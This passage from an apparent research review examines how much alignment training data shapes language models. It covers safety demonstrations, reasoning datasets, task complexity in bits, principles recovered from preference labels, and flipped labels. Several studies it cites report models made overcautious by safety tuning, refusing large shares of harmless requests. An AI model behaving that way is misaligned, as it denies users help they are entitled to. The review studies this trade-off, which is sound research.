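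Misra and colleagues conclude that demonstrations supply the form and reinforcement learning finds the method. The advantage of eight wrong examples over thousands of correct ones is less certain, since eight addition problems with correct answers led to only 60.9%. The 35.0% also partly reflects a strict grader that accepted only answers in an exact format. But the experiment shows that a model's score after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to its score after later training. The content came from a grader that had the right answers. For a behaviour specification, the grader would have to judge correctly whether a letter deceives the landlord, and no answer key covers every case.

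### Refusals from tens of examples to thousands

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 general ones. Adding just 100 made harmful responses less common, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially without lowering scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000, however, the model responded with unnecessary caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo.

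Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the same trade-off in finer steps by adding random samples of Bianchi and colleagues' safety data to 20,000 general demonstrations. Attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded about 58% of the time without safety data, 50.7% with 50 examples, 38.7% with 100, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples lowered the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but that was nearly a fifth of the remaining successes (the margins of error overlap slightly). Refusals of harmless requests rose with the amount of safety data.

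Harmful requests can stop providing any useful signal while the model is still changing. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on general demonstrations and 256 to 2,048 safety demonstrations. In the version below, every safety response was a refusal without an explanation. The harmless requests were worded like harmful ones.

| Safety demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B answered harmless requests | Gemma 2 9B answered harmless requests |
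|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 46% | 54% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 25% | 42% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 18% | 39% |

Llama's willingness to answer harmless questions almost halved between 512 and 2,048 examples. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this, because Llama's responses to those had stopped changing by 512. Gemma's willingness levelled off, so the number of examples that does damage depends on the model. The grading counted an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, which makes all the models look less helpful than they were, but this can't easily explain Llama's steady decline. When the safety responses gave reasons and left out the refusal phrase, Llama still answered 65% to 71% of harmless questions.

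The number of safety examples is also an incomplete measure of the dose, because their share of the training data varies too. Bianchi and colleagues' 2,000 demonstrations made up about 9% of their training data, while Kim and Kim's 256 made up a fifth of theirs. Adding safety data to a fixed general dataset raises both the number and the share, so these experiments can't show which of the two causes the extra refusals.

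Other recent measurements show that lowering the attack rate can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts reduced successful attacks from 11.5% to 2–3%. Refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to at least 32%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that wrongful refusals begin early in fine-tuning and gives a likely mechanism. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly it processes them. Early in training, the model may process a question about killing weeds so much like one about killing a person that learning to refuse the second makes it refuse the first.

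Adding harmless examples can reduce the spread if they resemble the requests the model wrongly refuses. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless data matched to the phrases that trigger refusals gave a much better balance than the general instructions in Alpaca. For the clause about third parties, a developer would therefore do better to add requests for honest letters to landlords than more recipes or poems.

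### A thousand examples of reasoning

Two studies seemed to extend LIMA's result to difficult mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model think for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 examples, compared with 6.5% for earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data.

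The datasets were small but extensively filtered. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used other models to remove the easy ones. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on the whole pool gave no substantial further gain. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, by length alone or by variety alone produced AIME scores about 30% lower on average.

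A model of this size could still do better, even though going from 1,000 examples to 59,000 brought no improvement. A similar model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, whereas the Gemini model behind the s1 data scored 60.0%, so the teacher may have limited the student more than the number of examples did. The teacher could also limit how well a student learns a specification if its demonstrations apply a clause incorrectly. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that more fine-tuning data still improved performance in mathematics, but that performance on the hardest questions reached a ceiling.

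Ye and colleagues attribute their result to the large amount of mathematics in modern pretraining data. They propose that the examples show the model how to use knowledge it already has, provided it also has room to reason at length. This supports the idea that a few demonstrations can bring out a familiar standard, such as honesty. It is much weaker evidence about which standard a model will favour when standards conflict, because a specification may require a choice that most human writing doesn't make, whereas mathematical answers are the same for every developer.

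The s1 data also taught a way of working more than it taught correct answers, since a grader judged only 53.6% of its solutions correct. The equivalent for the landlord letter would be a model that thinks carefully about the tenant, the landlord and the law before answering, but could still decide that a desperate tenant's need justifies the lie.

### Four causes of a plateau

A score can stop rising with more demonstrations because it has reached its ceiling, the new examples repeat the old ones, training has already selected a mode, or the model has learned the content. More than one explanation can be true at once, and each requires a different measurement.

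| Cause | Measurement | Result that would indicate it |
|---|---|---|
| The score has hit its ceiling | Test the same trained models on harder cases, scored for correct decisions | Models trained on more data do better |
| The examples repeat one another | Keep the dataset the same size but replace some examples with new kinds | Decisions improve on cases outside the training data |
| A mode has been selected | Track several traits that the data never showed, at each dataset size | The traits change together, then level off together |
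| The content has been learned | Test unfamiliar conflicts and exceptions where simpler rules give the wrong answer | The model decides correctly, and more varied data adds nothing |

Testing for a ceiling takes the fewest resources because it needs no new training. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the harmless questions served as this test and revealed a change that the harmful ones had not.

Repetition is harder to rule out, because a large dataset can still cover very little. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. Pham and colleagues chose refusals from a range of harm categories instead of at random, which lowered the attack rate from 38.7% to 31.4% with 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, the difference was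 less than one percentage point, perhaps because a random selection of that size already covers most of the categories. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding more safety data sometimes made attacks more successful, and suggests that narrow examples made the model overfit to a few local patterns.

If training works by mode selection, the benefit of more demonstrations should level off once one character is much more likely than the others. Broad changes from narrow data are a sign of mode selection. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests raised its refusals of such requests from 9% to 85%. Unsafe responses on other subjects fell from 26% to 0.1%, and refusals of harmless questions with alarming wording rose from 2% to 74%. A generally cautious character would explain all three changes, but so would a refusal phrase that had become too easy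 to trigger. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by measuring caution that involves no refusal, such as whether the model asks for confirmation before deleting a user's files.

Only the last cause justifies saying that the model has learned the clause, and it needs the most demanding test. The model would have to refuse a sympathetic tenant's request for the landlord letter, help plan the surprise party, and reject a lawful but deceptive request that a rule against forgery would allow. The experiments on safety data measured refusals of plainly harmful requests and of harmless ones with similar wording. A model that understands a request can tell a photo shoot from a shooting without choosing between two standards. These learning curves therefore don't show how many demonstrations it takes to change a value.

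## How many bits the data must supply

The size of a dataset in bits, after compression, limits how much a model can learn from it. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Bits are a better measure than the number of demonstrations, because a thousand near-copies of one refusal contain far less information than a thousand different cases. If pretraining has already given a model most of what it needs, a few bits of alignment data might be enough.

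### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a definition. They describe a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a function that grades each output. A program's score is its average grade. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

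C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length, the complexity becomes

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

and the difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ)

A program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model would need its own code for interpreting English and doing calculations, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model, it might need only a few lines of code and a short prompt. In these terms, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis claims that many useful tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

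No procedure can calculate these lengths in general, because nobody can rule out an undiscovered shorter program. But any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways. They counted the length of the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

One kind of program stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. It uses the model to compress the examples. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes little space. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Another kind stores the weights of a low-rank adapter, usually at 16 bits per number. A third stores a compressed prompt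 with a few worked examples.

The researchers applied these methods to SmolLM3 3B and to the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions that software can check, such as avoiding commas. Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, small training sets did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best when length mattered least.

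Some very short programs raised scores considerably. Without help, none of the three pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Much of that length was probably code, since the scripts for the prompting methods alone took about 3,700 bits. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference version, from 22.6 to 34.4.

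### What post-training shortens

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. They needed a program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, to get their best mathematics score from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B. Instruction following took about 3 megabytes, and SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference. On this evidence, post-training mostly makes it easier to get at what pretraining has made possible, although it also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's in mathematics rising from 58.4% to 82.8%.

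The researchers acknowledge that the post-training data for both model families included training material for the same mathematics and instruction-following tests. Post-training may therefore have already stored some of the missing kilobytes in the weights.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure also shows how loose an upper bound can be. It is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per parameter, so the program seems simply to have replaced every weight. But the mathematics training set compressed to about 30 million bits, less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored this data and repeated the training could in principle be more than a thousand times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work that compressed the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed dataset.

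The measure also changes what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which a new output layer reproduced the gains in safety but only part of the gains in mathematics. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate at mathematics. An ability can therefore take little information to bring out even when training the output layer alone cannot produce it.

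None of these tasks tests values, and no complete answer key for values exists. The score is also an average, so a program can score well while missing exceptions. If surprise parties make up 2% of requests that involve deception, a program that refuses all such requests scores 98%. The shortest program that meets a 98% target therefore doesn't need an exception for surprise parties. The bits needed to encode that exception would be counted only if the target were higher or surprise parties made up a much larger share of the test.

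A short program also doesn't mean that a small dataset is enough. The half-kilobyte program contains what an ideal teacher would need to send to that model, and ordinary training sends it much less efficiently.

### A short pointer to human values

In an older debate on AI risk, researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar argument about human values, which they said were too complex to write down as a formula. In a parable by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Yudkowsky argued that a complete description of the judgments a person would make is finite but long.

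Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had weakened this case. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers when asked which outcomes are good and which are bad, and Barnett judged them nearly as reliable as an average person's. A developer who needs a function that rates outcomes could then write a few lines of code that query the model. The values would still be complex, but the program could use the description of them already in the weights. In the notation of task complexity, C(T) would be large and C(T | θ) would be small.

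Barnett quotes an earlier distinction between the two lengths from a page on Arbital, a website where MIRI researchers explained their ideas. According to that page, a rule for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves, though as of 2017 nobody had a formal proposal that survived criticism. Barnett also suggests that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late for that understanding to help with alignment.

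Barnett's claim is narrower than many readers thought. Barnett does not say that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Barnett quotes, thinks a capable AI could of course work out what people value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". MIRI's technical agenda uses contraception to illustrate the difference between understanding and caring. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this does not make them object to birth control.

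Task complexity makes this reply more precise. Judging an outcome and acting on the judgment are different tasks with different scoring functions, so a short program for one doesn't guarantee a short program for the other. Barnett answers in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4 might be faking its apparently ethical nature, but he finds it simpler and more plausible that alignment generalises well, like many other properties of trained models. A year after the original post, he added that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary requests, but much weaker evidence about conflicts between the user's wishes and the specification, because most ordinary requests don't involve such a conflict.

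Critics also objected that "telephone a stranger and ask what is good" is a very short program, and nobody would think it solved the alignment problem. A defender can reply that a language model, unlike the stranger, could be part of the decision-making system and have access to all the same information. The objection still shows that it is easy to write a short pointer to something unreliable. Other critics doubted that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas would be a safe goal if a system much more capable than people pursued it to extremes. Barnett thinks this sets a higher standard than MIRI's early essays did. The dispute matters less for a behaviour specification that asks for sensible conduct in particular situations than for a goal that a machine is meant to maximise.

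A more practical difficulty is that the right pointer can be hard to distinguish from similar ones. "Do what is good", "do what a labeller would call good" and "do what sounds good" are all short, and in most ordinary cases they lead to the same response. A model that already understands all three needs very few bits to pick one out, but the training data has to supply those bits through examples where the three lead to different responses.

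### Picking one value system out of a million

Suppose a developer wants to settle 20 yes-or-no questions about conflicts, such as whether honesty towards outsiders takes priority over sparing the user embarrassment. The answers can combine in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million. If a model starts with a million equally likely candidates, singling out the intended one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. A training case supplies

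log₂ (candidates before the case / candidates after it)

bits, where the candidates that remain are those that agree with the verdict in the data. A case that divides the candidates in half supplies 1 bit, so 20 perfectly chosen cases could be enough.

Real cases are rarely so well chosen. In the invented example below, almost every candidate refuses to write the tenant's false salary letter.

| Training case | Candidates left | Bits supplied |
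|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | – |
| Refuse to write the landlord letter | 999,000 | 0.001 |
| Refuse 10,000 more letters of the same kind | 999,000 | 0 |
| Decline to help hide a diagnosis from an anxious parent | 499,500 | 1 |
| Help plan a surprise party | 449,550 | 0.15 |
| Refuse to write a lawful but misleading advertisement | about 112,400 | 2 |

After more than 10,000 examples, the data has supplied just over 3 of the 20 bits, nearly all from three examples. As in the arithmetic of mode selection, the extra letters add nothing because every remaining candidate would refuse them. Wrong labels would reduce how much each example supplies.

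Candidates can start out with different probabilities. Singling out one with an initial probability of p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a familiar standard with a probability of one in four needs only 2 bits, while an invented charter with a probability of one in a billion needs 30. The sound part of the pointer argument is that pretraining can make the intended standard so likely that very little data is needed, provided the standard resembles what many people have written.

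Demonstrations usually contain far more than 20 bits, but most of those bits don't concern the behaviour being taught. If a refusal is 200 tokens long and each token carries an average of 1.5 bits given the model's predictions, the refusal contains 300 bits. If the model was equally likely to help or refuse, the decision to refuse accounts for about one of those bits, and the rest determine the wording, layout and reasons. A label on a preference pair adds at most one bit to the information in the two responses. The labels on the roughly 260,000 pairs that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 could therefore supply at most about 32 kilobytes.

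The true amount was probably much smaller. A large portion of the data paired a large Qwen model with a small one, and the single rule "prefer what the larger model wrote" reproduces every label in that portion.

### Recovering principles from preference labels

If preference data transmits a specification, it should be possible to reverse the process and recover the specification from the data. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, attempted this with a language model. The model reads each labelled pair and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and checks how often each rule agrees with the labels. It then combines the best into a list, and a language model uses the list to label the pairs again. The aim is to find a list c of at most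 n principles that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels assigned using c)

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on 30 pairs they built from three arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs. They then used human judgments from AlpacaEval, a collection of responses to general instructions. They drew up each list from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65.

| Labels | Labelling model | Agreement without a list | Agreement with the recovered list |
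|---|---|---|---|
| Three arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval with every label reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The middle row shows why high agreement can be misleading. GPT-4o reproduced nearly three-quarters of the human labels with no list, and the recovered principles made it slightly worse. Most of its agreement when given the list could therefore have come from preferences it already had. When the researchers reversed the labels, those preferences conflicted with the labels, so the model needed the list to match them. With the list, GPT-4o matched most of the reversed labels, though agreement was lower, at 61.5%, in a larger test with 324 pairs. GPT-3.5 reached only 39.5% with the lists that GPT-4o had written from the 65 pairs.

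A broader test gave similar rates. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three preference datasets with six language models, allowing up to 30 principles per list. On average, the lists reproduced 64.5% of labels not used to write them. A refined procedure, which discarded weak principles early and rewrote doubtful ones using cases where they failed, raised this to 65.5%.

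These rates look less impressive in bits. If the two labels are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, predictions that are right 65% of the time supply about 0.07 bits per label, out of a possible 1. Part of the shortfall arises because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, and no list of principles can reproduce their inconsistencies. Even so, a developer who read one of these lists would know fairly little about what a model would learn from the labels.

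### How much of what comes back is style

Findeis and colleagues print three of the lists they recovered from the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, which contain 15 principles in total. About nine of these concern wording, tone, length or layout, including two that favour redundant information and one that favours responses that are "overly verbose and repetitive". None mentions honesty or harm. Clifford and colleagues print ten principles from the basic method and ten from the refined method. About four of the basic method's principles concern style, compared with about two of the refined method's. Most of the others favour accuracy, completeness or useful detail.

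These counts come from a few printed examples, but a larger test by Findeis and colleagues also found a strong link between style and preference. They checked a selection of possible biases against about 13,000 preferences from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset of conversations, many on controversial topics. Where a rule favouring numbered lists applied, it predicted the human choice 62% to 73% of the time. A rule favouring overly long responses applied to most pairs but predicted only 52% to 58% of choices. The results do not prove that annotators chose responses for these reasons, because a long response may also be more complete.

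Ordinary preference data may also fail to reveal the values that matter most. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Preferences* that a principle seldom appears in preference data if the models that wrote the responses already follow it, because both responses then satisfy it. Rules against rare but serious harms are also hard to recover, since few conversations involve them. A dataset from two well-behaved models might include no pair in which one writes the landlord letter. The recovered list would then omit deception, however much the annotators cared about it.

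The principles recovered depend on the data. When Findeis and colleagues applied their method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using only 100 labelled pairs at a time, every list included a principle against promoting illegal actions. Lists from the helpfulness part often emphasised a helpful tone and engaging the user. So the prominence of style in the AlpacaEval lists reflects general-purpose preference data more than preference labels as such.

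Even a clear preference can have several explanations. Bell and colleagues describe a user who wrote, in nonsense words, about having "a flurk in my glooben". Both responses politely asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator explained that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. Someone who saw only the label might conclude instead that the annotator wanted more detail.

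The ambiguity remains even with thousands of labels. Clifford and colleagues compared two lists that different models had recovered from PRISM. One emphasised understanding the user's concern and the context of personal relationships, while the other favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on matters such as cash flow. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new labels. Agreement with the labels gave almost no reason to choose between them, although training on one list would presumably produce a different model from training on the other.

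### Why a list does not determine a decision

Suppose the recovered list contains three principles: give users what they ask for, show sympathy to people in difficulty, and do not help deceive third parties. For the tenant who wants the salary letter, the first two principles support writing it and the third forbids it. A model that weights the principles equally writes the letter, while a model that gives priority to the rule about deception refuses, even though both follow the same list.

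Clifford and colleagues measured how often this kind of gap changes the result. They kept the principles fixed and compared a language model that applied the whole list with a majority vote among the principles. The two methods chose the same response 73.4% of the time with the basic lists and 78.4% with the refined ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. Decisions that seem to be based on the principles therefore depend partly on how the language model itself weighs one principle against another.

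The missing weights can contain a lot of information. There are 30! ways to put 30 principles in strict order, so specifying one order takes up to log₂ 30!, or about 108 bits, beyond the text of the principles. Real priorities take more bits because they depend on context. A specification might rank honesty above kindness in a job reference but let kindness take priority when a friend asks about a haircut.

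Language models can also disagree about how a single principle applies. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured only 72.2% of the time. A model asked the same question twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement was inconsistency and the rest reflected different readings of the same words. Findeis and colleagues saw a related drop in agreement when they gave other models a list of principles written by GPT-4o. Using this list, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed AlpacaEval labels 70.0% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus agreed with them 58.9% of the time.

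The same gaps arise in the forward direction, when a grader uses a specification to label training data. Where the specification leaves a priority open, the grader chooses one, and the trained model may learn that choice as though the developer had made it. Clifford and colleagues recommend looking for such cases before training by having a different model apply the same principles, then asking people to examine the pairs whose labels change. These pairs are also likely to be among the most useful in the dataset, because their labels can teach the model which reading the developer meant.

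## What shuffled and flipped labels show

If labels teach a model the content of a specification, corrupting the labels should damage what it learns. Models trained on corrupted labels often still do surprisingly well, and some have improved after training on random rewards. Whether these results show that labels never taught much, as supporters of the format view can argue, depends on what each test removed from the data.

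A dataset might contain requests for help with letters, each with a response that helps, a response that refuses, and a label showing which is better. Researchers could corrupt such data in four ways.

| Change | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choose every label by tossing a coin | All information about which response is better | The requests, the responses and their layout |
| Reverse a random share of the labels | Part of that information | A weaker signal in the same direction, if the share is below half |
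| Reverse labels by a rule, such as whenever the better response is longer | The original standard, wherever the rule applies | A consistent signal for a different standard |
| Move responses to other requests | The link between a request and its response | The overall mix of responses, including the share of refusals |

The last change, moving responses to different requests, suits demonstrations better than preference pairs. Hewitt and colleagues also removed the link between request and response when they deleted the requests and trained on responses alone, and their models still learned to answer. Their result may not carry over, because moving the responses would be harsher. A model trained to follow a question about pasta with a refusal to write to a landlord is learning to ignore the question.

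### Random labels in a prompt

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 labelled examples and asked them to label a new case. The tests covered up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A model could be given a glowing film review labelled "negative" and a hostile one labelled "positive", and still label the next review correctly.

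Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label itself. The examples had evidently shown the models what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. Adding more than eight examples raised scores little, whether the labels were right or random. Min and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to convey these simple features, and that larger datasets mainly help a model learn which label goes with which input.

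These results make sense if a prompt can help a model in two ways. Task recognition means working out which familiar task the examples come from, such as judging whether a review is favourable. Task learning means picking up a link between inputs and labels that the model did not already know. Random labels leave plenty of clues for recognising the task but no such link to learn.

Later studies found that labels matter more than those averages suggest. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues showed in 2022 that the damage from wrong labels varies widely between tasks and setups. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in prompts and found that small models largely kept to the usual answers, while the largest models tended to follow the reversed labels. Jane Pan and colleagues, also in 2023, replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, which give little clue to a familiar task. They found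 that task recognition improved little with model size or extra examples, while task learning improved with model size and, in larger models, with extra examples.

Wei and colleagues' finding is compatible with GPT-3's tolerance of random labels, because a capable model can pick up a consistent alternative rule from reversed labels but not from random ones. Min and colleagues tested labels that were always wrong, but they reported the results for two smaller models. One of these, GPT-J, kept 97% of the benefit of correct examples in multiple choice, although its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

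Bad labels therefore do less harm when the task is more familiar to the model. A few examples could lead a model to apply the clause against deceiving third parties even if some of them had the wrong verdict. But a model could learn the shipping charter that Baines and colleagues invented only from examples that followed it.

### Wrong examples in instruction tuning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the effect of wrong examples in training prompts. They fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each training prompt contained a task definition, a worked example and a new input. In one version of the data, the worked example had the right format but a wrong answer. With up to 50 training instances per task, the model trained on this version performed almost as well as the one trained on the original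 data. At 200 instances per task, it performed slightly worse.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of labels than it first appears, because Kung and Peng put the wrong answers only in the prompt and still trained the model on the correct output for each new input. The experiment measures how much a model relies on a worked example in its instructions, and a model that always sees wrong examples can learn to ignore them.

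The comparison with random guessing supports the format view better. Before training, the model answered about 13% of classification questions correctly. Training on one instance per task raised this to 43%, but choosing at random from the allowed labels scored 42.6%. The same training raised the share of answers in an allowed format from 27% to 97%, so almost all of the early gain could have come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 instances per task, the model scored 52%, about nine points better than guessing, so it learned content later and more slowly than format.

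Wrong examples did more harm when Kung and Peng used them at test time, lowering scores for every version of the model, mostly on analogy tasks. The worked example in an analogy task may be the only clue to the relation being tested, so the model has to learn from it rather than just recognise a familiar task.

### Flipped preference labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four preference datasets and randomly flipped a growing share of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The paper concludes that flipping has no effect on performance until it reaches 30–40% of the labels, but these figures show more damage than that. A model with a best accuracy of 70% that kept 78.9% of it would score 55%. Since guessing is right half the time, the model would have lost about three-quarters of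 its advantage over guessing.

Accuracy also ignores how strongly a model prefers one response to the other. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the formula. If people prefer response a with probability p, then after flipping at rate e the share of labels that favour a is

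(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p at 0.9 and e at 0.3, this comes to 0.66. A reward model fitted to the labels sets the gap between the two scores at ln[p / (1 − p)], with p taken from those labels, so the gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The better response still scores higher, so accuracy does not change. But the language model now gains less than a third as much reward by moving away from its starting point, while the penalty for moving stays the same.

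To measure the effect on the finished model, Wang and colleagues trained models with DPO after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They had GPT-5 compare each model's responses with those from before the preference training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
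| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

On summaries, the Llama model's lead over its starting point shrank from 22 points to 6. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also found that DPO changed a model more slowly when the labels on 10% or 30% of the pairs were swapped, and did clearly worse at 40%.

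Much of the lost content was still in the data. Wang and colleagues designed a version of DPO that accounts for wrong labels. With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the Llama model trained this way had a win rate of 85.6%, compared with 85.4% for ordinary DPO with no added flips.

### Why partial flipping proves little

To see how much information survives, write a label as +1 if it favours response a and −1 if it favours response b. Suppose the original labels average m. After random flipping at rate e, the average is

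(1 − e)m + e(−m) = (1 − 2e)m

so the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. If the preference is weak, single labels scatter around their average by about 1, with or without flipping, and the average of n labels has an error of about 1/√n. The ratio of signal to error is then

(1 − 2e) × m × √n

If a share e of n labels is flipped, the dataset is about as informative as (1 − 2e)²n clean labels, because both have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

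Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound with the same form for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. Under simplifying assumptions, the trained model's error is at most of the order of

[1 / (1 − 2e)] × √(d/n)

where d is the number of trainable parameters. Putting (1 − 2e)²n in place of n in the bound for clean data, √(d/n), gives the same expression.

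A limit in bits follows from information theory. A label that is wrong with probability e carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits.

| Share flipped | Signal left | Clean labels that 10,000 are worth | Most bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 80% | 6,400 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 60% | 3,600 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 40% | 1,600 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 20% | 400 | 0.03 |
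| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.00 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, 10,000 labels can still supply nearly 1,200 bits. Settling 20 yes-or-no questions about conflicts between values takes only 20 bits, provided the labels bear on those questions. If a score would have levelled off with 1,600 clean labels, flipping 30% of 10,000 will barely lower it. Robustness to flipping is therefore a sign that the dataset is redundant, but it does not show how much content the labels carry.

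Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this rule. More data helped most with SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points. Under the rule, flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to cutting the dataset to 16% of its size, or about 2.6 halvings, which should lower accuracy by 6 to 12 points. The models kept 84.9% to 94.4% of their accuracy. If their best accuracy was about 75%, they lost 4 to 11 points, which is close to the prediction.

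Random label errors do the most harm to rare exceptions in a specification, because the data repeats them too few times to correct for the errors. Suppose 100 pairs concern false letters to landlords and three concern surprise parties, and 30% of the labels are flipped at random. A majority vote among the 100 labels gives the right verdict more than 99.99% of the time. With only three labels, the figure is 78%, hardly better than the 70% from a single label. An overall accuracy score is unlikely to reveal this harm.

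### Errors that follow a rule

The calculation also assumes that errors fall evenly across the data. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depended on response length and made shorter responses look better. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and measured how often it favoured the response that people had preferred. The comparison includes Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues designed to withstand wrong labels.

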